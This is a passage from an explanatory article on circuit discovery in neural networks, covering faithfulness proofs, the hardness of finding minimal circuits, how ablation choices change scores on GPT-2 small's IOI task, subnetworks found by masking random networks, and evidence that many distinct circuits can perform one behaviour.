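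| Network's task | Parts in network | Parts kept, sampled check | Parts kept, with proof | Sampled circuits that were input-robust | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

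The sampled search took less than a second, but most of its circuits stopped matching the model somewhere in the region. The proved circuits had only one to three more parts on average. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation also did poorly on patching robustness. On the object-recognition network, only 46% of the zero-ablation circuits and 33% of the mean-ablation circuits stayed within the tolerance for every permitted replacement value.

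Requiring both kinds of robustness can also make the faithfulness test monotonic, so one greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit. This holds if the replacement values come from a region at least as large as the input region and any mixture of values from different inputs counts as possible.

In that case, researchers can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, groups of parts whose removal breaks every circuit. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set, so the smallest selection that includes a part from each gives a lower limit on circuit size. On the digit network, they searched for blocking sets of up to three parts, and in some runs the size of the greedy circuit equalled this limit.

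These proofs cover inputs between the sampled ones, but only near the chosen images and only for networks far smaller than GPT-2 small. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. The proofs also establish that a certified circuit gives nearly the same answer as the model throughout the region, but do not show whether it reaches that answer by the same steps.

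### Why nobody can promise the smallest circuit

Faster computers might not close the gap. Adolfi and colleagues studied how the computation needed to find a circuit grows with the size of the network. They analysed circuits of individual neurons in multi-layer perceptrons, and removed neurons by setting them to zero. The MLP blocks in transformers are networks of this kind, so the results are also relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in language models.

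Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a circuit within a given size limit that matches the network's output on a single input is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, since one only has to run it, but unless P equals NP, no algorithm can find one in every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on all possible inputs, because even checking a proposed circuit then means ruling out a disagreement on every input.

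Finding a circuit close to the smallest is also hard in general. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close as desired in percentage terms, and they rule out several probabilistic shortcuts under standard assumptions. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. Counting the sufficient circuits is also intractable, which matters to anyone trying to show that theirs is the only one.

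However, an efficient algorithm can find a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input, and Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well equipped to do this. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, and a quasi-minimal circuit may contain many parts that do nothing. They suggest that this is why circuits from automated searches are often larger than necessary or unfaithful on new inputs.

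These are all worst-case results. A trained network might have a structure that makes its small circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues leave that possibility open, though they think the experimental evidence so far is against it. So for a model the size of GPT-2 small, "the smallest circuit" in practice means the smallest that a particular search found. When two searches return circuits of different sizes, the larger one is not the smallest possible, and the smaller one may not be either.

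### The score depends on how parts are removed

Every criterion so far takes F(C) as given, but F(C) depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues list six choices that together define an ablation:

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test of IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Grain of the graph | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| Kind of part | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
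| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled, random noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Corrupted values into a clean run, or clean values into a corrupted run | Corrupted into clean |
| Set to replace | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

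They then rescored the same IOI circuit by the share of the model's logit difference that it recovers, the measure on which Wang and colleagues reported 87%. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating at every token position, rather than only outside the positions in Wang and colleagues' description, also lowered the scores. Depending on the combination of these choices, scores could exceed 100% or fall below 0%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name by a larger logit difference than the full model does, and a score below 0% means that it gives the wrong name the higher logit.

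The most suitable of these tests is arguably the one that ablates edges at particular positions, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of such edges. The median score on that test was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues think that such results would have reduced Wang and colleagues' confidence in their circuit and might have led them to choose different edges.

Some of the variation comes from details that have nothing to do with the model. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over all prompts, for the circuit and for the model, and then divided one average by the other. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gives a different result. Suppose that on one prompt the model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3, and that on another the model's is 1 and the circuit's is 2:

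| | Model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average first, then divide | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100% |
| Divide first, then average | | | 137.5% |

On the real IOI prompts, dividing first also gave substantially higher percentages. Using more prompts to compute the replacement averages raised the score as well. The circuit did better on prompts where the giver's name comes first ("John and Mary... John gave") than where it comes second.

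The example also shows that two poor matches can average out to a perfect score. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. If the circuit captured the model's method, there would have to be some explanation for why it overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others, and Wang and colleagues don't give one in their account of the circuit.

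The choice of ablation method also affects results for tasks other than IOI. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions, and found that with edge ablation it scored much better with mean values than with resampled ones. They also tested a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, for recalling whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Ablating the whole model with mean values left accuracy at about 33%, the rate for guessing among three sports. With resampled values it was 0%, because the inserted values came from an athlete in a different sport and pointed to a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation. This doesn't refute the researchers who found the circuit, because they wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and had not claimed to have the full circuit.

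### Two correct circuits for one program

Nobody knows the right circuit in a trained model, so a low score could mean a bad circuit or a bad test. Miller and colleagues therefore used tiny transformers whose every step is known in advance, because a program called Tracr compiles them from written code. One of them, X-Proportion, takes a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For "y, x, z, x, w", the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

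The model's only active attention head has an edge coming directly from the input. The program uses this edge for one thing, to tell the head the position of each letter. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation:

- Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with its value on a different string. The third letter is still third in the new string, so the position information is unchanged and the output stays the same. The correct circuit leaves the edge out.
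- Zero ablation wipes out the position information, and the model fails. The correct circuit includes the edge.

Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested ACDC and two other searches on this model. All three searches used or approximated resample ablation, but the reference circuit was the one for zero ablation, so none of them could recover it fully. ACDC already worked on edges, and Miller and colleagues adapted the other two searches to do the same. When they then used the resample-ablation circuit as the reference, all three searches recovered it perfectly, so the earlier failures had come from the choice of reference circuit.

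Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task." The edge belongs in the circuit if working out each letter's position is part of the task, but not if the position is treated as given. The same choice arises for IOI, where a circuit tested with zero ablation also has to supply the information that a name comes next.

On this view, a researcher who reports a circuit for "IOI" without saying how the other parts were ablated has not fully specified what the circuit does. Two different circuits can both be correct because they do slightly different tasks. This explains the differences between zero, mean and resample ablation, but not all of the variation. The choice to divide before or after averaging, for example, has no bearing on what GPT-2 small does. When such a choice changes the score, the score is less precise than a figure like 87% suggests.

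Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers ablate edges to test a circuit made of edges, and that they test a circuit with specified positions at those positions. They think the other choices often have no clearly correct option, so they advise researchers to describe their procedure exactly and consider which task they expect the circuit to do.

### Choosing the best replacement value

Another response is to look for a replacement value with a principled justification, as Li and Janson do in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They point out that replacing a part's output deletes the information it carried about the prompt and can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the deletion is evidence of how much the model depends on the part. If a head that should write "Mary" writes "Alice" instead, the later layers lose "Mary" and also receive "Alice".

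To keep spoofing low, Li and Janson replace the part's output with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of loss(model with the part fixed at a, full model)

The average loss over the task's prompts measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the full model's. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the part's mean output. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any particular one.

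Replacing a component's output with the best constant provably does no more damage on average than any other replacement chosen independently of the prompt. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so they cannot do less damage than the best one. Drawing a value at random from other prompts causes a loss equal to the average of the losses from different constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. If another method of this kind shows more damage, the excess must come from spoofing.

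Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as inserting a value from another random IOI prompt, and 11% as much as zero ablation. So for a typical component, most of the damage measured with the other three methods comes from the replacement value.

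Whole circuits showed the same pattern. Li and Janson searched for the best IOI circuit of 1,000 edges under each kind of ablation and compared how far its predictions were from the model's:

| Value used for the removed parts | How much lower the loss is with optimal ablation |
|---|---|
| Value on the matching three-name prompt | 32% |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 62% |
| Value on another random IOI prompt | 88% |

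Li and Janson also rescored the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-found IOI circuit had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other ablation methods, searches found circuits with fewer edges than the hand-found one and a loss 84 to 85% lower. Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, because the people who built the hand-found circuits understood the model's method in detail and had probably included the important parts.

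That argument assumes that the hand-found circuit is roughly right, which is what a faithfulness test is supposed to check, so the circuit cannot be both evidence for the test and something the test has confirmed. Optimal ablation also helps the circuit, because training adjusts the constants that replace all the removed parts together so that the circuit does well. The full model never runs with those constants in place. A low loss therefore shows that the circuit can do the task when the rest of the model is replaced by constants chosen to help it.

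Under optimal ablation, Li and Janson's method, the task a circuit has to perform still depends on the ablation. The constant that replaces a component's output can carry anything that is true of every prompt, such as the fact that a name repeats, so the circuit may only need to work out which name it is. The method determines which replacement value best isolates the effect of deleting a component, but researchers still have to decide which information the circuit should have to produce by itself.

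### Which claim each test supports

The last two of the six choices, direction and set, determine which claim a test is about. Miller and colleagues set out the four combinations:

| Prompt | What the researcher replaces | Result if the circuit is good | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Everything outside the circuit, with corrupted values | The model still does the task | Sufficiency |
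| Clean | The circuit, with corrupted values | The model fails | Necessity |
| Corrupted | The circuit, with clean values | The model recovers the clean answer | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted | Everything outside the circuit, with clean values | The model still fails | Necessity |

Ablating all the edges outside the circuit during a clean run is a stricter test of sufficiency than inserting clean values into the circuit during a corrupted run. With insertion, information about the clean prompt can leave the circuit through outside edges and help produce the answer. Ablating those edges prevents this.

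Completeness tests sufficiency, necessity and the cases in between by removing the same set of circuit components, K, from the circuit and the full model, then comparing the two. When K is empty, this compares the intact circuit with the full model, which is the sufficiency test. When K is the whole circuit, it compares a fully ablated network with the model minus the circuit, which is the necessity test. Minimality differs from necessity because it concerns the circuit running alone. A head can be essential to the isolated circuit even if other heads can replace it in the full model.

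None of these tests measures whether a circuit is unique or whether its parts do the same work in the full model. In the XOR network, two circuits with no parts in common both score perfectly. One consists of v₁ alone, which copies x₂. The other consists of v₂ and v₄, which combine x₁ with x₁ XOR x₂ to recover x₂. Each gives the right output on every input when run alone, and deleting either one from the full network leaves an output that is always 0. Both are complete, because for every possible K, removing K from either circuit gives the same output as removing K from the full network. Both are also subset-minimal. Their scores differ only in the number of parts, and the full network runs all six of its parts.

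## Subnetworks created by the search

A mask search turns parts of a network on and off until the network's output is right, much as ordinary training adjusts weights. The search could therefore produce a subnetwork that performs the task even if the full model computes the answer in another way or cannot do the task at all. The clearest evidence for this comes from untrained networks.

### Masks on untrained networks

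These experiments grew out of attempts to make networks smaller. In 2018 Frankle and Carbin trained small image networks, deleted the weights that ended up close to zero, reset the remaining weights to their values from before training, and trained again. The smaller networks did as well as the originals, but only when they started from those values. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) left out the second round of training. An untrained network that sorts handwritten digits into ten classes gets about 10% of them right. Deleting weights by Frankle and Carbin's method, and leaving the rest at their random starting values, raised accuracy to nearly 40%.

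Zhou and colleagues concluded that "masking is training". The mask sets to zero the weights that training had pushed towards zero, so it moves them in the direction training would have. When they kept only large weights whose sign had not changed during training, accuracy rose to about 80%. These masks still came from a trained copy of the network. They then froze the random weights and trained only the switches, by gradient descent. The table compares the best masks found this way with ordinary training of the same networks, on images that neither process had used. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten categories.

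| Network | Images | Random weights, learned mask | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Two convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | 66.3% | 69.2% |
| Four convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Six convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | 76.5% | 78.3% |

For these best results, Zhou and colleagues gave all the weights in a layer the same size and left only their signs random.

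Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, did the same on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives each weight a score, runs the network with only the top-scoring weights in each layer, and updates the scores with the straight-through estimator that DiscoGP also uses. They prove that whenever one weight replaces another in the subnetwork, the loss on the current batch of images falls, provided the loss is smooth enough. An ordinary training step also aims to reduce this loss. In a Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million random weights, which again differed only in sign, edge-popup found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that classified 73.3% of the images correctly. A trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, also scored 73.3%. With random weights drawn from a normal distribution instead, the subnetwork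 scored 68%.

The same method works on transformers. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) searched for masks that leave a subnetwork able to translate text. Their subnetwork scored 29.45 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, on the IWSLT14 translation benchmark. When they supplied embeddings from a trained model and left the other weights random, the score rose to 34.14, or 98% of a small trained transformer's score.

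Testing a circuit on fresh prompts would not reveal that the search had created it. The classifiers that Zhou and colleagues and Ramanujan and colleagues built by searching also worked on images held back from the search, so they had not just memorised answers.

Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis claims instead that a random network contains a sparse subnetwork that can match the full network after being trained on its own. The weights of a lottery ticket still have to learn the task, unlike the weights under a mask like Zhou and colleagues', which never change. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) distinguishes the two and notes that further training does not help the subnetworks edge-popup finds. Theorists confusingly call the claim about untrained weights the "strong" lottery ticket hypothesis. The strong version is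 the one that matters for circuits, because it concerns what the choice of parts can achieve by itself.

Since random weights contain no knowledge of digits or photographs, that knowledge must enter through the mask, which the search fits to labelled examples. *Double-Scoring* (2026), which introduces a newer way to extract masks from frozen networks, suggests that a second model could learn to predict the mask from a summary of the dataset.

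### Why some subset nearly always works

Take six random numbers: 0.91, 0.64, 0.22, −0.13, −0.37 and −0.58. Each can be in or out, which gives 2⁶ = 64 subsets and 64 sums. Suppose a trained network has a weight of 0.45 that the random numbers must imitate. The closest single number, 0.64, is off by 0.19. But leaving out only 0.22 gives

0.91 + 0.64 − 0.13 − 0.37 − 0.58 = 0.47

which is off by 0.02. If the weight to imitate is −0.30, then 0.64 − 0.37 − 0.58 = −0.31 comes within 0.01.

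The same approach works inside a network. One connection of weight w can be replaced by n parallel routes, each of which multiplies the signal by its own random number before the results are added. Deleting some routes leaves a connection whose weight is the sum of the remaining numbers, so the right subset approximates w. Each extra route doubles the number of subsets. Coming within ε of any target in a fixed range takes on the order of 1/ε random numbers if only the best single number is used, but only on the order of log(1/ε) if the best subset is used.

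Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, extend this from one weight to a whole network. Let the target be any fully connected network of width d and depth l. Their theorem covers a random network with

depth 2l and width C × d × log(dl / min(ε, δ))

where C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, some mask on this random network matches the target's output to within ε on every input of bounded size. The target's weight matrices must also not amplify their inputs. For a target 500 neurons wide and two layers deep, with ε and δ both at 0.01, the logarithm is about 11.5. Doubling the target's width only raises it to 12.2. An earlier proof had required the random network to be wider by a factor that grows with d⁴l². Pensia and colleagues also prove that, for two-layer networks, no random network can do the job with much less than theirs.

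They tried the idea on a digit classifier with 397,000 weights, using about 21 random numbers for each weight, which gives about two million possible subsets per weight. An optimisation program took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores to choose the subsets, and the resulting network matched the original's accuracy of 97.19%. Finding the best subset is NP-hard in general, so practical searches like edge-popup look for a good subset, not necessarily the best one.

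The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the same random network contains a subnetwork that approximates each target network of the given size. For example, it contains both a digit classifier and a network that classifies every 3 as a 7. The labels a researcher gives the search determine which one it finds.

Circuit searches also choose subsets of a sum. The earlier formula for edge ablation can be rearranged as

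input to node v = sum over all edges of a′(u) + sum over kept edges of [a(u) − a′(u)]

For a given prompt and its corrupted version, the first sum is fixed if the earlier nodes keep their outputs. The mask then determines which differences are added.

Coarse masks, such as an edge mask on GPT-2 small, are much less flexible than masks over individual weights. Pensia and colleagues delete individual weights, whereas one edge of GPT-2 small carries 768 numbers that a single switch changes together. Landing within 0.01 of an arbitrary target on each of 768 numbers between 0 and 1 would take roughly 5,000 independent on/off choices, but fewer than 160 edges feed any one input. *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* (2023) gives a guarantee for removing whole structures from image networks, but it requires a random network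 that is polynomially larger, whereas Pensia and colleagues need only a logarithmic factor. Edge masks still have some freedom, because finding an IOI circuit only requires ranking the right name above the wrong one on each prompt, rather than hitting 768 targets.

### Searching where there is nothing to find

A successful search is evidence of a mechanism only to the extent that the search would be less likely to succeed without one. Suppose a search finds an accurate subnetwork in 95% of models that have the mechanism and in 90% of models that lack it. Finding one then barely changes the odds that the mechanism is there. To estimate the second figure, researchers have to run the same search on models known to lack the mechanism.

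Cao and colleagues did this when they introduced subnetwork probing. They searched for masks in trained BERT, in a copy with random layers but the original word embeddings, and in a copy with everything random. The tasks were labelling parts of speech, working out which word each word depends on grammatically, and finding the names of people, places and organisations. The scores, in percent, use each task's standard measure:

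| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The search still reaches 87.5% with random layers, so only about six points of the 93.4% score for parts of speech depend on what BERT's layers learned. Cao and colleagues had expected a high score here, because a word's embedding often settles its part of speech without context. For grammatical dependencies, the gap between trained and random layers is almost 33 points, which is much better evidence that the trained layers contribute. Some of the score in every column also comes from a small classifier that Cao and colleagues trained on top of each subnetwork.

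The masks also kept about the same share of weights in every layer of BERT with random layers, whereas in trained BERT the kept weights were concentrated in particular layers, which came earliest for parts of speech and latest for names. This difference would be hard to explain if the search had built both kinds of subnetwork from scratch.

Such a control is most needed when the mask keeps about half of the weights, because the number of possible masks is largest there. Ramanujan and colleagues got their best results from random networks when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that subnetworks found in a translation model with Cao and colleagues' method kept on average 56% to 69% of the weights in each layer. High accuracy from a mask of that size is weak evidence unless the same search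 does worse on random weights.

Other interpretability methods have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had run a great many statistical tests without correcting for the number. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism, and proposes a general test for such cases:

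1. Run the method on the trained model and record how well the explanation fits.
2. Make B copies of the model with random weights, and run the same method on each.
3. Count the copies on which the explanation fits at least as well as it did on the trained model.
4. Compute p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random models rarely give an explanation this good. Twenty copies are enough to get p below the usual cut-off of 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

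The paper applies this test to probes, the small extra networks that researchers train on a model's activations. Probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted whether a film review was positive far better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

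The choice of score also matters for the learned features of sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A standard score, which measures how well short descriptions predict when a feature is active, was often similar for the two. The score fell almost to chance only when they replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise every time the word appeared. A more specific measure did separate the trained and random models. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few.

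*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines a test in which researchers match a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm, swap activations between inputs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. When the matching rule was flexible enough, over 80% of the predictions were correct on models with random weights. A flexible rule can create the apparent match to the algorithm, much as the mask in a circuit search can create a subnetwork that performs the task.

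Some methods pass when tested on random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for readable features in individual dimensions of a model's activations. On random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of 175 candidates reached the threshold for a discoverable feature. On a random Mistral 7B, 11 did. The comparison used only one set of random weights per model, but it shows that a search can find no features in a model that has learned none.

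Controls of this kind are rarer for circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of toy models that found many incompatible explanations, some in random networks. Recent controls in language models have mostly compared the circuit with other edges of the same trained model. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that each of their 75 ACDC circuits did better than 100 random sets of edges.

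Comparing a subnetwork with random ones cannot rule out that the search created it, because a subnetwork created by the search would also beat random ones. Zhou and colleagues found that an untrained network reaches 98% accuracy on handwritten digits with a learned mask, but stays at 10% with random masks. Beating random edges therefore shows that the search chose better than chance, but not that the model had the mechanism before the search began.

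An untrained GPT-2 small has no useful output for ACDC to match, so finding a subnetwork that matches it well would not mean that the subnetwork could do IOI. A fair control would search the untrained model for a subnetwork that picks the right name or matches the trained model's output.

### What the size of the mask adds

Defenders of circuits can reply that the masks on random networks are large. Edge-popup did poorly when it kept very few weights, whereas the subnetwork ACDC found in GPT-2 small completes the two-digit years with only 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. If real tasks need much smaller masks on trained models than on random ones, a small mask is a sign that most of the computation was in the model before the search.

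The percentage of weights kept is a poor measure of a subnetwork's size, because it can be low simply because the full network is large. When Ramanujan and colleagues widened their random networks while holding the number of kept weights fixed, the percentage fell but accuracy rose, because the search had more weights to choose from.

A better measure is the number of bits needed to write down the mask, because this limits how much the search can have put into it:

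| Subnetwork | What the mask selects | Bits, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, parts of speech | Any of 72 weight matrices in trained BERT | 72 |
| ACDC, two-digit years | 68 of 32,000 edges in trained GPT-2 small | 700 |
| Zhou and colleagues, handwritten digits | Any of 266,000 random weights | up to 266,000 |
| DiscoGP, IOI | 1.79% of about 85 million weights in trained GPT-2 small | 11 million |
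| Ramanujan and colleagues, ImageNet | 30% of 69 million random weights | 61 million |

The reply is strong for the first two rows, because so few bits can add little to what the parts already do. It is weak for DiscoGP. The DiscoGP mask keeps only 1.79% of the weights, but it holds about 40 times as much information as any mask on Zhou and colleagues' digit network could, and a mask on that network was enough to build a good classifier from random weights. The small percentage therefore doesn't rule out that DiscoGP built its IOI circuit, though this comparison doesn't show that it did.

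The tasks in the table also differ in difficulty, and choosing between two names is much easier than classifying photographs. To compare sizes fairly, researchers would have to run the same search on both the trained and the random model, with the same task, ablation and required accuracy.

Even then, a random network may be too weak a control. It lacks the mechanism, but it also lacks the useful parts that a trained model has, such as heads that copy names or detect repetition. A search could combine these parts in a way that the model never does. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work that used a mask to adapt a network trained on ImageNet to new tasks, and other work that adapted language models with masks instead of further training. Because trained parts are much more useful than random ones, a mask that combines them in a new way could be far smaller than a mask on a random network.

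A control task keeps the trained model but replaces the original task with one the model cannot have learned. For IOI, a researcher could search for a subnetwork that picks the first name when the sentence mentions a drink and the second name otherwise. Ordinary text gives a model no reason to learn that rule, so the search largely created any subnetwork that follows it. Researchers have tried a similar nonsense task on weight-sparse models, in which almost all weights are zero.

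If the arbitrary rule requires a mask about as large as the real task does, the small size of the real circuit is no evidence for a mechanism. If the arbitrary rule requires a much larger mask, the model probably contained most of the computation for the real task before the search began. Even then, the intact model might produce its answers in some other way, because a model can contain a computation that it does not normally use, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

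## Many different subnetworks for one behaviour

Even if a subnetwork was already in the model and not created by the search, it may be one of many that do the task equally well. A single search finds only one of them, and that subnetwork's score doesn't show how many others exist.

### Parts that take over after damage

In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found three attention heads, which they call name movers, that attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. To check whether they had missed any similar heads, they ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began copying the name instead.

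They picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, these heads behaved in different ways. Four acted much like the main name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of each clause. Such backups can make an important head look almost useless when it is ablated.

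Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation was caused by dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network at each training step and so trains the network to work without them. However, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, also found compensation in language models trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer in a model recalling facts, another layer made up for part of the loss, which they called the hydra effect.

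They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the token the model considers most likely, which could also hide damage from ablation. Suppose the late layers cancel half of whatever score reaches them. Ablating a head that adds 2 to the score of "Mary" then lowers the final score by only 1, even though no other part of the network has taken over its function.

Both studies describe what a model does after damage. They leave open whether an undamaged model contains several complete circuits for one task.

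### Every circuit in a tiny network

The only certain way to count circuits is to try every mask, which is possible only in very small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. They then ran every possible subnetwork with all the other neurons and connections deleted, and 85 of them gave the right answer on all the test inputs.

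They then asked what steps each of the 85 carries out. An interpretation assigns every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits its activations. The same neuron can fit more than one gate. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs is an OR gate if a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5:

| Inputs | Activation | "On" above 0.5 | "On" above 1.5 |
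|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

An interpretation of a whole circuit is valid only if its gates fit together from layer to layer. Even with this restriction, the 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each.

Méloux and colleagues also worked from algorithms to neurons. They took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates, looked for neurons that might implement each one, and tested each match by swapping activations between inputs. Both algorithms predicted every resulting output correctly, in a total of 159 different placements in the network. So even a test that covers internal steps as well as outputs did not narrow the candidates to one explanation.

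Méloux and colleagues did not require the circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may be smaller circuits with useless parts added. Many of the interpretations are also different readings of the same neurons. But the count of interpretations leaves out any in which several neurons together represent one gate.

The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though Méloux and colleagues counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components. No network had exactly one interpretation. In networks with three neurons per layer, the number fell as they raised the number of logic gates the network was trained to compute from one to four, and showed no clear change after that. They had expected a fall because a network trained on more tasks has fewer spare components for each one.

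A language model is far larger than these networks but also has far more to do, so the two effects work in opposite directions. The toy experiments cannot show which is stronger. Méloux and colleagues also found the problem in one somewhat larger network, which distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, each of which could be joined to any working circuit in the earlier layers.

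Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that a researcher should dismiss an entirely different explanation just because it needs one more node.

### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP to learn a mask over edges, with zeros in place of everything removed. After finding one circuit they ran the search again, with an extra charge for reusing its edges:

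extra charge = λ × (sum of sigmoid(l) over the first circuit's edges) / (number of edges in the model)

As before, l is the adjustable number that controls each edge's switch. The penalty steers the second search away from the first circuit's edges unless they are needed for the task.

On IOI, this gave two circuits that both chose the right name on every prompt:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
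| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share about 46, an overlap of 1.9%. The circuits' overlap is therefore roughly twice what chance predicts, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. For their other tasks, which covered grammar and code documentation, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%.

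The extra penalty explains some, but not most, of the difference between the circuits. When Chen and colleagues ran the search on IOI twice without the penalty, from different random starting points, the two circuits still shared only 18.5% of their edges.

The circuits look more alike when compared by node. A and B each include about 70% of the model's nodes, and the overlap between those two sets is 64%. So they share many heads and MLP blocks but keep different connections between them.

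Chen and colleagues then collected 20 IOI circuits, with an average of about 930 edges each. Together the circuits used 7,382 edges, of which only 11 appeared in all 20. They take this as evidence against a common core. But 20 random sets of that size would cover about 14,300 edges and almost certainly have no edge common to all 20, so the searches clearly select some edges more often than others. Also, even an edge that each search keeps 80% of the time has only about a 1% chance of appearing in all 20 circuits.

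Chen and colleagues think these circuits differ from backup heads because they are already active in the undamaged model. But the last row of the table suggests that they are not independent routes. In the imaginary model with two identical circuits, deleting one leaves the other working. Deleting A from GPT-2 small leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, along with about 30,000 others, yet accuracy drops to chance. Either both circuits depend on the 96 edges they share, or the other 30,000 edges prevent B from working. DiscoGP's objective also rewards masks that leave the rest of the model at chance, so the search selected for this result.

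### A circuit of three edges

The 11 edges common to all the circuits produced the right name on more than 90% of prompts when run alone. Chen and colleagues tried every smaller combination of them and found that three edges were enough to get 86.7% of prompts right. These three edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to an attention head called 10.7, and then to the output.

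According to Wang and colleagues, head 10.7 is one of the heads that lower the right name's score. In the intact model, it attends to "Mary" and lowers the score of "Mary". This head is an odd centre for a circuit that finds the right name.

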